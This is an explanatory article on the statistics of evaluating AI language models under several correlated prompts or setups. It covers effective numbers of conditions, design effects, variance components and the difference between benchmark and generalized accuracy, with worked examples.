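# Whether testing an AI model under several correlated conditions narrows uncertainty about its capability

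## What does a score under several prompts or setups measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is usually the share it gets right. That share can also change with the wording of the prompt, the required answer format, the tools the model may use, and the harness. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its system prompt, tools, memory handling and action loop. Evaluators therefore often run the same benchmark under several setups and report the average or the best result.

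Ten scores from running the same questions under ten prompts carry less information than ten independent scores, because they share a model, a question set and an answer key and so tend to rise and fall together. How much less depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, which evaluators often leave vague. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. It lists how to separate best-case and worst-case performance from average reliability among the field's open questions.

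### Four items under three conditions

An item is one question or task in an evaluation. An elicitation condition, or condition for short, is one way of getting the model to attempt the items, such as a prompt wording, an answer format, a harness or a setting. Suppose an evaluator gives a model four items under three conditions and scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Condition A might be the plain question, B a rewording of it, and C the question plus a request to reason step by step.

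| Condition | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Condition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 |

Statisticians call a test design crossed when it pairs every item with every condition. The condition score is the model's average score over all items under one condition.

These results could support four different estimates of the model's capability. The average over all twelve cells is 7/12, or about 58%. The best single condition, A, gives 75%. The model solves every item under at least one condition, which would give 100%, but it solves only item 1 under all three, which would give 25%.

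All four figures are correct, and any of them could be called the model's "true capability", but each suits a different user. For a company that will build one fixed prompt into its product, the relevant figure is 75%, provided it holds up on new items. People who phrase questions in their own way will get closer to 58%, if their phrasings resemble A, B and C. The 100% applies to someone who can try all three setups on each problem and recognise a right answer on sight, while someone who needs the answer to stay right when the wording changes should expect 25%.

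Each cell holds a single run, and language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so the 1 for item 3 under condition A may have been luck. A replicate is a repeated run of the same model on the same item under the same condition. Ten replicates of that cell might produce six correct answers, which would put its expected score near 0.6. Evaluators cannot remove all the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make the model always pick its most likely next word. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary at that setting, partly because of how providers batch requests.

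### Three targets

Three of the possible targets matter most for the question of whether extra conditions help.

- **Benchmark accuracy** is the model's expected accuracy on exactly the items in the benchmark.
- **Generalized accuracy** is its expected accuracy on the wider population of items that the benchmark is taken to sample.
- **Best performance** is the highest expected score the model reaches under any condition in a stated set.

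Both accuracies are incomplete until the evaluator names the conditions. In the table, 3/4 is an estimate of benchmark accuracy under condition A, while 7/12 is an estimate of benchmark accuracy averaged over A, B and C. Best performance also depends on which conditions are included, because adding a fourth could raise it but never lower it. The 3/4 is also an estimate of best performance over the three conditions, but it is probably too high because the evaluator picks the best condition after seeing the scores. The 100% is not best performance in this sense, because the model doesn't solve all four items under any single condition.

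A model's best score can be far above its average across prompts. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with large collections of paraphrased instructions. On a task about rhyming words, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7b scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average. That model is several generations old, so the size of its gap is no guide to current systems. The paper argues, regardless of the gap's size, that the purpose of the evaluation should determine the metric. It recommends maximum performance for developers who will embed the model behind one fixed instruction and average performance for those who want to know how robust the model is to paraphrase.

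They also proposed a combined score, which multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. For the rhyming task, it is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted the maximum, the average and the combined score. The combined score may be useful for ranking models, but 0.32 is neither the score to expect under any particular instruction nor the average over the instructions, so it estimates none of the three targets above.

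Official guidance has moved in the same direction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also notes that the rule for combining several attempts at an item (their mean, a majority vote, or credit for any success) changes what the evaluation measures. It defines capability elicitation as bringing out the model's abilities at the level relevant to the evaluator's purpose, which need not be the upper limit.

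### Variance, standard error, confidence interval, correlation

Four statistical terms are needed to say how far an estimate may be from its target.

Variance measures spread: it is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The condition scores in the table are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.583. Their distances from it are 0.167, −0.083 and −0.083, and the average of the squares is about 0.014. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, returns to the original units and here is about 0.12, or 12 percentage points. (An evaluator who regards the three conditions as a sample from a larger family divides by two instead of three, and gets a variance of 0.021.)

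The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target due to chance alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a model with an even chance of being right on each question drawn for a 100-question test. The number it gets right has a standard deviation of 5, so its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If one model scores 50 and another 52, the draw of questions could easily produce that difference. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, so halving it to 2.5 points takes 400 questions.

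The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. In a fictional example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a model scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, which gives an interval from about 64.1% to 66.9%. The 95% means that if the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

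On small benchmarks, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true accuracy less than 95% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With four questions, the formula breaks down. Condition A's score of 75% has a standard error of about 22 points, which gives an interval from 33% to an impossible 117%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from roughly 30% to 95%, so four questions establish little about the model's accuracy.

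Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (in step). Across the four items, conditions A and B have a correlation of 0.58, because they agree on every item but one. A and C have a correlation of −0.58, and B and C have a correlation of 0. These values mean very little with only four items. On real benchmarks, some items are easy under almost any wording, like item 1 here, and others are hard under every wording, which raises correlations. When the target is generalized accuracy, positive correlation makes a second condition partly redundant. This redundancy can be measured by the effective number of conditions, which is the number of independent conditions that would give the same precision as the correlated ones actually run.

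### Why the two accuracies have different intervals

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST report AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Their data come from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

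The average score over a benchmark's items can estimate both accuracy on that fixed benchmark and generalized accuracy, but the two estimates need different intervals. According to NIST's summary of the report, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of these items from a larger population. An interval for accuracy on the fixed benchmark reflects only the model's inconsistency on each item.

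Under Miller's assumption that a model's chances of success on different items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance between repeated runs on the same item averages 1/6. On a benchmark of 100 items with one run each, the standard error is then 4.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.0 points for generalized accuracy. Ten independent runs per item reduce these to 1.3 and 3.2 points, which removes most of the uncertainty about accuracy on these 100 items but much less of the uncertainty about accuracy on similar items.

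Confidence intervals are commonly calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. These intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include differences in difficulty between items as uncertainty even though the items are fixed. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be reliably better on the published questions while the evidence that it is better at that kind of question remains weak.

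Keller and colleagues favour a generalized linear mixed model, a form of regression that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. It also splits the total variation into variance components, one for each source, which can differ a good deal even when average scores are identical. The tested models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, and their performance varied more between questions. Extra replicates would therefore improve the precision of a generalized accuracy estimate less on the table problems than on the argument task.

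Differences between benchmark items can exceed differences between AI systems. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared systems' scores through a programming interface (API) with their scores in the chat products that ordinary users see. In its statistical model, the variance between items within a benchmark was 0.040, ten times the variance between systems (0.004).

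According to NIST, which accuracy to measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Wang is stricter. He considers it appropriate to look only at the noise from repeated answers when the specific questions are themselves the goal, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an attempt on a famous open problem. Most claims about capability extend beyond the questions tested, so generalized accuracy usually suits them better. However, it treats the questions as a random sample from a wider population. Miller describes that population as hypothetical and unseen, and benchmark builders seldom draw questions at random from anything like it. The interval accounts only for chance in which similar questions were chosen, not for other differences between the benchmark and the skill it is meant to measure.

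### Random error and constant error

Everything so far concerns random error, which pushes some measurements up and others down. Measurements can also be wrong by a constant amount. *Ideal Measurement Model*, a set of DePaul University course notes, writes an actual measurement as the true value plus random error plus bias, an unknown systematic error. A Macmillan statistics textbook explains that averaging several measurements reduces their variation, which is one reason the international bureau of weights and measures combines the readings of many atomic clocks. Reducing bias is not as simple, because it requires a better instrument.

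Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A model that would correctly answer 80 items, including those five, will score 75 on average. If random error moves each run's score by about 4 points, the average of sixteen independent runs has a standard error of about 1 point (4 divided by the square root of 16). Adding runs tends to bring the average closer to 75, but it doesn't reduce the 5-point error caused by the answer key.

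The choice of condition can produce the same kind of error, depending on what the evaluator wants to measure. Running every prompt through the API introduces no bias if the evaluator wants to know how the system performs through the API. But if they want to know how it performs in the chatbot, any average difference between the API and the chatbot biases every score, and running more prompts through the API doesn't reduce this bias.

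## How much does another correlated condition add?

Averaging sixteen independent runs cuts a random error of 4 points to 1 point because independent errors partly cancel. The errors in one model's scores under sixteen prompts are correlated, so they cancel less. If the evaluator happened to draw easy items, the score will be too high under nearly every prompt, and averaging over the prompts will leave most of that error.

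### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on the same items under k conditions and averages the scores to estimate generalized accuracy over those conditions. Each score differs from its expected value over the wider population of items by a random error. Assume every error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. Then ρ is also the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that the conditions have in common.

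The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. The covariance of two errors is their correlation times their two standard deviations, here ρσ². There are k variances and, counting each pair in both orders, k(k−1) covariances, so the sum of the scores has variance kσ² + k(k−1)ρσ². The average is the sum divided by k, and its variance is therefore the variance of the sum divided by k²:

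Variance of the average = σ²[1 + (k−1)ρ]/k = σ²[(1−ρ)/k + ρ]

The first term in the last bracket comes from errors specific to each condition, and it shrinks as k grows. The second term comes from errors the conditions share, and it doesn't contain k, so adding conditions doesn't reduce it.

If each condition has a standard error of 5 points and the correlation between conditions is 0.5, averaging two conditions lowers the standard error to 4.3 points, and averaging ten lowers it to 3.7. Adding more conditions can't lower it below 3.5. An evaluator who treated the ten conditions as independent would divide 5 by the square root of 10 and report 1.6 points, less than half the true figure.

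An evaluation gives only one score per condition, which is too few to calculate a correlation between scores, but the evaluator can get it from the item results. If the evaluator draws items independently, the correlation between two condition scores equals the correlation between the item results under those conditions. In the four-item example, this correlation is 0.58 for conditions A and B.

### The effective number and its ceiling

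The average of n independent conditions has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for n gives the effective number of conditions:

Effective number = k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. The standard error approaches √ρ times that of a single condition and never falls below it.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, k = 5 | Effective number, k = 20 | Limit, 1/ρ | Lowest standard error, relative to one condition |
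|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Going from five conditions to twenty nearly doubles the effective number when ρ is 0.1, but adds only 0.04 to it when ρ is 0.8.

Going from k to k+1 conditions adds (1−ρ) / {[1+(k−1)ρ][1+kρ]} effective conditions. If the correlation ρ between conditions is 0.5, the second condition adds a third of an independent condition and the sixth adds about a twentieth.

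In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the same ceiling for repeated answers from one model. They show that the effective number reaches half its limit at (1−ρ)/ρ draws, or nine when ρ is 0.1. At that correlation, they calculate that the tenth draw is worth about 0.25 of an independent draw and the hundredth about 0.008. Their claim that a thousand draws carry roughly the information of the first ten is a little overstated, since by their formula the first ten are worth 5.3 independent draws and the thousand are worth 9.9.

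The correlation can be so high that the effective number of conditions gets close to its ceiling almost at once. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items repeatedly. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

All of this concerns averages. Bay and Yearick limit the formula to the fraction of attempts that succeed, and note that the chance of at least one success keeps rising after the precision of that fraction has levelled off. For the same reason, the effective number doesn't measure what a condition contributes to an estimate of best performance. A twentieth prompt may add nothing to the precision of the average but still have the highest score.

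### How many conditions give a chosen precision

An evaluator planning a test may want to work backwards, from m effective conditions to the number k that will supply them. Starting from m = k/[1+(k−1)ρ], multiplying out gives m(1−ρ) + mρk = k. Collecting the terms in k gives:

Conditions needed = m(1−ρ) / (1−mρ)

With ρ = 0.2, an evaluator needs six actual conditions to get three effective ones, 16 to get four, 36 to get 4.5, and 196 to get 4.9. Reaching five or more is impossible, because the formula's denominator is zero at five and the formula gives a negative number of actual conditions beyond that (−24 for six effective conditions).

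The variance of the average always stays above ρσ². Having m effective conditions would require a variance of σ²/m, which is ρσ² or less once m reaches 1/ρ. The number of effective conditions therefore stays below 1/ρ.

Halving the standard error takes four effective conditions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Six conditions are enough if the correlation ρ is 0.1, but no number is enough if ρ is 0.25 or higher. At ρ = 0.8, an evaluator has to run twenty conditions to cut the standard error by a tenth.

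The evaluator also has only an estimate of ρ, and close to the ceiling a small error in that estimate greatly changes the number of conditions needed. At ρ = 0.2, 16 conditions give four effective ones. Getting four would take 26 conditions if the true correlation were 0.22, and 12 if it were 0.18.

### Neighbours and forecasters

Survey statisticians worked this out decades ago. To save on travel, interviewers often question several households in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble one another. Leslie Kish measured the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, the ratio of the actual sampling variance to the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Lynn and Gabler trace the expression 1 + (b−1)ρ to Kish's work of 1965, where b is the number of people interviewed in each cluster, and note that it requires clusters of equal size. Dividing the number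 of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which for a single cluster of k conditions is the effective number above.

Kish, Groves and Krotki (1976), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, calculated design effects for eight surveys in five countries. They advise carrying ρ from one survey to the next rather than the design effect, which depends heavily on cluster size. A ρ of 0.10 gives a design effect of 5.9 in clusters of 50 people. The advice suits AI evaluation too. A report that ρ was 0.5 lets someone planning to run five prompts work out how many independent prompts those are worth, while a report that twenty prompts were worth 1.9 independent ones is of little direct use to them. But Kish and colleagues also found that ρ could differ by a factor of 100 between variables in the same survey, so a value measured on one benchmark may be a poor guide to another.

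A survey's variance keeps falling as interviewers visit more neighbourhoods, because each neighbourhood is a new cluster. Conditions run on one set of items all belong to a single cluster, so their effective number has a ceiling. Drawing fresh items reduces the variance further, as visiting another neighbourhood does in a survey.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources, such as experts, whose estimation errors are related. They dealt mainly with errors that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several variables). They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and they described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". They also found that as the number of sources grows, the value of the information to a decision-maker can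 level off well below the value of knowing the truth.

If the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated, the normal model gives the same formula, k/[1+(k−1)ρ]. Under this model, weighting the sources unequally can't get past the ceiling. The sources are interchangeable, so the plain average is already the most precise weighted average.

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, examined how much one more correlated expert contributes. Clemen and Winkler's algebra implies that the answer is usually very little, which Morrison and Schmittlein called surprising. When dependence among the experts isn't uniform, it may be harder to state a single number of independent experts to which they are equivalent. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, could give an exact number in some cases but only upper and lower bounds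 in others.

### Unequal correlations and unequal variances

Some pairs of real prompts are more correlated than others. Two versions of a question that differ by a comma will produce nearly the same results, while asking for only the answer and asking for step-by-step reasoning may not. If the variances are equal, the formula for a plain average remains exact when ρ is replaced by the average pairwise correlation, because the variance of the sum depends on the covariances only through their total. Maurice Kendall, who directed the World Fertility Survey, derived the design effect in this form in his foreword to the study by Kish and colleagues.

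Researchers now use the average correlation this way for panels of language models that grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the errors of nine such models had an average correlation of 0.394 with a reworded grading prompt, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.17 independent graders.

One divided by the average correlation is the limit on the effective number of independent conditions only if further conditions would be about as correlated as the present ones. An evaluator who has run ten paraphrases and then adds a quite different format will lower the average correlation and raise the limit.

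*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the average-correlation formula gives the variance ratio for plain averages only when the error variances are equal. Suppose two conditions have standard errors of 3 and 5 points and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is (9 + 25 + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 5)/4 = 12.25, so its standard error is 3.5 points. If both conditions estimate the same quantity, the first condition alone gives a more precise estimate than the average. Even the best weighting, with 92% on the first condition, only reduces the standard error from 3 points to 2.98.

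### Two families of five prompts

Prompts often come in families of near-duplicates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this in tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, where the prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so the number of prompts overstates the information they carry.

An evaluator might use ten prompts, five paraphrasing a plain question and five paraphrasing a request for step-by-step reasoning. In this illustration, the correlation is 0.8 between prompts in the same family and 0.3 between prompts in different families. Of the 45 pairs of prompts, 20 are within a family and 25 are across families. The average correlation is therefore (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.3)/45 = 0.522, and the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.522) = 1.75.

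Calculating the variance in two stages shows where the loss occurs. The average of five prompts within one family has a variance of σ²(0.2/5 + 0.8), or 0.84σ². Averaging removes only 16% of the variance because the prompts are so alike. The two family averages have a covariance of 0.3σ², so their mean has a variance of σ²(0.84 + 0.3)/2, or 0.57σ². One divided by 0.57 is again 1.75.

The same correlations give very different results for other sets of prompts. The last column is based on an assumed standard error of 5 points for one prompt alone.

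| Prompts run | Average correlation | Effective number | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from one family | 0.80 | 1.22 | 4.5 |
| 2, one from each of two families | 0.30 | 1.54 | 4.0 |
| 10, five from each of two families | 0.52 | 1.75 | 3.8 |
| 3, one from each of three families | 0.30 | 1.88 | 3.7 |
| 10, two from each of five families | 0.36 | 2.38 | 3.2 |
| 10, one from each of ten families | 0.30 | 2.70 | 3.0 |

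Three prompts from three families narrow the uncertainty more than any number of prompts from two families, because even unlimited paraphrases in both families would raise the effective number only to 1.82.

An eleventh prompt from either of the two existing families would very slightly raise the variance of the plain average, from 0.5700σ² to 0.5702σ², because tilting the average towards one family adds more variance than averaging one more paraphrase removes. An eleventh prompt from a third family would lower the variance to 0.53σ².

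*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports a real case with milder blocks. Its 21 grading configurations had an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and all 21 were worth about 2.6 independent graders. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. A new family does add more, but the difference is modest for the first addition. A second configuration raises the effective number of graders to 1.31 if it comes from the same family and to 1.49 if it comes from another. At a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of different families would be worth less than three independent graders.

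An effective number describes a variance, so it can't always replace a real count. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula for a number of successes is a first-order heuristic. The paper recommends modelling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the probability of success vary between clusters.

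### Unequal weights

An evaluator may weight the conditions unequally, for instance because most users phrase their questions in one way. If the weights add up to 1 and all pairs have correlation ρ, the variance of the weighted average is σ²[(1−ρ)S + ρ], where S is the sum of the squared weights. S is lowest when the weights are equal, where it is 1/k. So 1/S replaces k in the earlier formulas, and the floor is still ρσ².

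Suppose one of five prompts gets a weight of 0.6 and the other four get 0.1 each. S is then 0.4, so the five prompts count as 2.5 equally weighted ones. At ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1.43, compared with 1.67 under equal weights.

Kish proposed a shortcut in 1987 that multiplies one factor for unequal weights by another for clustering. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, showed that the shortcut never understates the variance when clusters are of equal size. It can badly overstate the variance when all the conditions form one cluster. For the five prompts above, the correct variance is 0.7σ², but the shortcut gives 1.2σ², which is more than the variance of a single prompt.

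When prompts come in families, unequal weights can improve precision. Suppose the evaluator has eight paraphrases from the first family and two from the second, with correlations of 0.8 within a family and 0.3 between families, as before. Weighting all ten prompts equally gives an effective number of 1.52, slightly less than the 1.54 from running one prompt from each family. Giving each family half the total weight raises it to 1.72.

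Changing the weights can also change what the average estimates. If the model scores higher with step-by-step reasoning, an average that gives those conditions half the weight estimates a higher accuracy than one that gives them a fifth. Evaluators should therefore choose weights based on the intended use first and precision second.

### Negative correlation

If the errors from two conditions tend to have opposite signs, averaging the two results reduces error more than averaging results from two independent conditions. With a correlation of −0.5, the effective number of conditions is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, and with a correlation of −1 the errors cancel completely.

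Many conditions can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. A variance is never negative, so 1 + (k−1)ρ can't fall below zero, and the average correlation among k conditions can't be lower than −1/(k−1). For ten conditions the limit is about −0.11. Bay and Yearick point out that interchangeable attempts that could in principle continue forever can't be negatively correlated at all, so sampling more paraphrases from a large pool won't produce negative correlation.

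An evaluator can sometimes build opposed conditions on purpose. If a model tends to choose the first option in multiple-choice questions, items will look too easy when the correct answer comes first and too hard when it comes last. Running each item again with the options in reverse order swaps the two groups, so these errors tend to cancel. Some items are hard in either order, which pushes the correlation back up, and the overall correlation may well stay positive, but reducing it still helps. If reversing the order lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3, the two conditions are worth 1.54 independent ones, compared with 1.33 for two ordinary paraphrases.

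## Which uncertainties shrink when the same items are reused?

The correlation ρ measures how much error the conditions share, but it doesn't identify where that error comes from. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, separates the sources of error by estimating a variance component for each. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) credits the defining treatment to a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Examiners can use the theory to estimate how much a student's essay mark depends on the choice of topic and marker. In an AI evaluation, it would be the choice of items and conditions.

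### Splitting the variance by source

Suppose a model attempts N items under C conditions in a crossed design, with R replicates of every combination. The result of any one run is the sum of five parts:

Result = overall average + item effect + condition effect + interaction + replicate error

The overall average is the model's generalized accuracy across the wider family of conditions from which the evaluator chose these C. The item effect is positive for items that are easier than average, and the condition effect is positive for conditions under which the model scores above its average. The interaction captures how results for a particular item and condition depart from these two effects, as when a rewording helps on one item and hurts on another. Replicate error is the random variation from one run to the next.

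The evaluator averages all N × C × R results. An item's effect is the same in every run of that item, so the average contains only N separate item effects, and they contribute the item component divided by N to its variance. The average also contains C condition effects, N × C interactions and N × C × R replicate errors. If all of these are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

Variance of the average = item/N + condition/C + interaction/(NC) + replicate/(NCR)

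*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the same rule of division for essay tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends it to language models, adding terms for temperature and the choice of model.

Adding conditions reduces every term except item/N. That term is also the covariance between any two condition scores, because the item effects are all that the two scores have in common. Dividing it by the variance of one condition score gives the correlation:

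Correlation between condition scores = (item/N) / [item/N + condition + interaction/N + replicate/(NR)]

The condition scores are correlated because the conditions reuse the same items. If the evaluator drew fresh items for each condition, the correlation would be zero.

The formula treats the conditions as random draws from one family, so it applies only to conditions that belong to the same family. Messing requires prompt variants to have the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring, and treats a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate design factor. By that rule, conditions A and B in the four-item example belong to one family, but condition C falls outside it because it asks for step-by-step reasoning.

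### Two hundred items under five prompts

Suppose an evaluator runs each of a benchmark's 200 items once per prompt, and the variance components are 0.16 for items, 0.0004 for conditions (the prompts), 0.03 for their interaction and 0.03 for replicates. These values are invented, but their sum, 0.2204, matches the variance of right-or-wrong results for a model that answers about 67% of items correctly. The condition component means that the model's expected scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

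With one prompt, the variance of the score is 0.0008 + 0.0004 + 0.00015 + 0.00015 = 0.0015, so the standard error of generalized accuracy is 3.87 points. Using five prompts on the same items lowers it to 3.07 points. More prompts can't lower it below 2.83 points, the square root of the item term (0.0008).

Five prompts with 200 fresh items each would give five independent scores and a standard error of 1.73 points. This takes the same 1,000 runs as testing all five prompts on one set of 200 items, but it requires 1,000 items instead of 200.

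For benchmark accuracy, the item term drops out because the target is accuracy on these 200 items alone. The standard error is 2.65 points with one prompt and 1.18 with five, and it approaches zero as the evaluator adds prompts.

In generalizability theory this is called fixing the items. Fixing a source of variation makes the estimate more precise because the result then applies to a narrower range of situations (Brennan, 2003). In Brennan's example of an essay test with three topics and two markers, treating the three topics as the only ones of interest cuts the error variance from 0.12 to 0.05.

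An evaluator can fix the prompts too, if these particular prompts are the only ones that matter. That gives four possible targets for the same data, with these standard errors in points:

| Accuracy to estimate | One prompt | Five prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On similar items, under similar prompts | 3.87 | 3.07 | 2.83 |
| On similar items, under these prompts only | 3.32 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
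| On these items, under similar prompts | 2.65 | 1.18 | 0 |
| On these items, under these prompts only | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0 |

When estimating accuracy on similar items, the correlation between scores from two conditions is 0.53 if the estimate is meant to apply to similar prompts and 0.73 if it is meant to apply only to these prompts. Five prompts are worth 1.60 independent ones in the first case and 1.28 in the second. The correlation is lower in the first case because generalizing to other prompts makes the differences between prompts an extra source of error, not because the data are better. Averaging over more prompts reduces that error.

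When the target covers similar prompts, the correlation also depends on the benchmark's length. Going from 200 items to 2,000 lowers it from 0.53 to 0.16, because the item term shrinks tenfold while the condition component stays at 0.0004. Five prompts are then worth 3.07 independent ones, and the standard error falls from 2.26 points with one prompt to 1.29 with five. An evaluator planning a longer or shorter benchmark should therefore reuse the variance components from an earlier test and recalculate the correlation.

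Reusing items helps when the goal is to measure best performance, because the evaluator has to find out which prompt is better. The item effects are the same under both prompts, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example, the standard error of the difference between two particular prompts is 2.45 points when both are tested on the same 200 items and 4.69 points when each is tested on a separate set of 200.

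Some evaluations alter each item separately instead of applying the same set of prompts to every item. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures models' sensitivity to prompt changes, analyses its alterations as nested within items, meaning that each alteration belongs to one item. No condition effect is then shared across the whole benchmark, so all the variance due to wording is also divided by the number of items. If each of the 200 items got its own randomly drawn wording, the standard error for a single run of the benchmark would be 3.32 points instead of 3.87.

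### Estimating the components

An evaluator can estimate the item component from a crossed table by averaging the covariances between all pairs of conditions. To get the condition component, they take the variance of the condition scores and subtract the part that interaction and replicate error alone would produce.

For the four items and three conditions in the earlier example, the three covariances are 0.17, −0.17 and 0, so the estimated item component is zero. The estimated condition component is −0.056, but a variance cannot be negative. Twelve results are too few to estimate these components. Even on a large benchmark, an evaluator who uses five prompts has only five condition scores from which to estimate how much prompts differ.

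With only one run per cell (one item under one condition), the interaction between item and condition can't be separated from replicate error, the random variation between repeated runs. If a model solves item 4 only under condition C, for example, a single run per cell doesn't show whether C suits that item or the model was lucky. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives this as the statistical reason for running each cell more than once.

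Some standard errors can be calculated without separating the interaction from replicate error. When R is 1, the formula divides both components by N × C, so their sum is enough to calculate the standard error for similar prompts. The evaluator needs separate values to predict how much reruns would reduce uncertainty, or to calculate the standard error for these items under these prompts only. In that last case, the interaction is part of the quantity being estimated, so only replicate error contributes to the standard error.

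### Intervals from reruns alone

Suppose the evaluator runs the 200 items ten times under one prompt and calculates an interval from the spread of the ten scores. The items and the prompt never change, so the spread reflects only replicate error. The standard error is 0.39 points, and the 95% interval extends about 0.8 points either side of the average.

This interval is correct for accuracy on these 200 items under this prompt. But the same average has a standard error of 3.69 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy over similar prompts, so the interval should extend about 7.2 points either side. The narrow interval would contain generalized accuracy only about 16% of the time. Further reruns would lower that percentage, because they shrink the interval's width towards zero while the standard error stays above 3.67 points.

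Two of the ten benchmarks in Messing's survey, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, report intervals that account for the sampling of items. Both rank chatbots by comparing their answers. Messing is therefore slightly too harsh in writing that current practice at best reports intervals from repeated sampling at identical settings, which leave out variance from the prompt, the items and their interactions. None of the ten benchmarks separates out the variance due to prompts or interactions.

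Another mistake is to count every rerun as a new item. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. For the median model, treating the 495 runs under one prompt as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for accuracy on new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for accuracy on the fixed 99.

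Zhou and colleagues also calculated that even unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. The limit would be 42% if chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across problems, as Miller assumes. It was lower here because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation for reruns to average out. The temperature was 0.3, and reruns would probably have helped more at higher settings.

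They still recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot test, because a single run can't show how much of the variance is replicate error.

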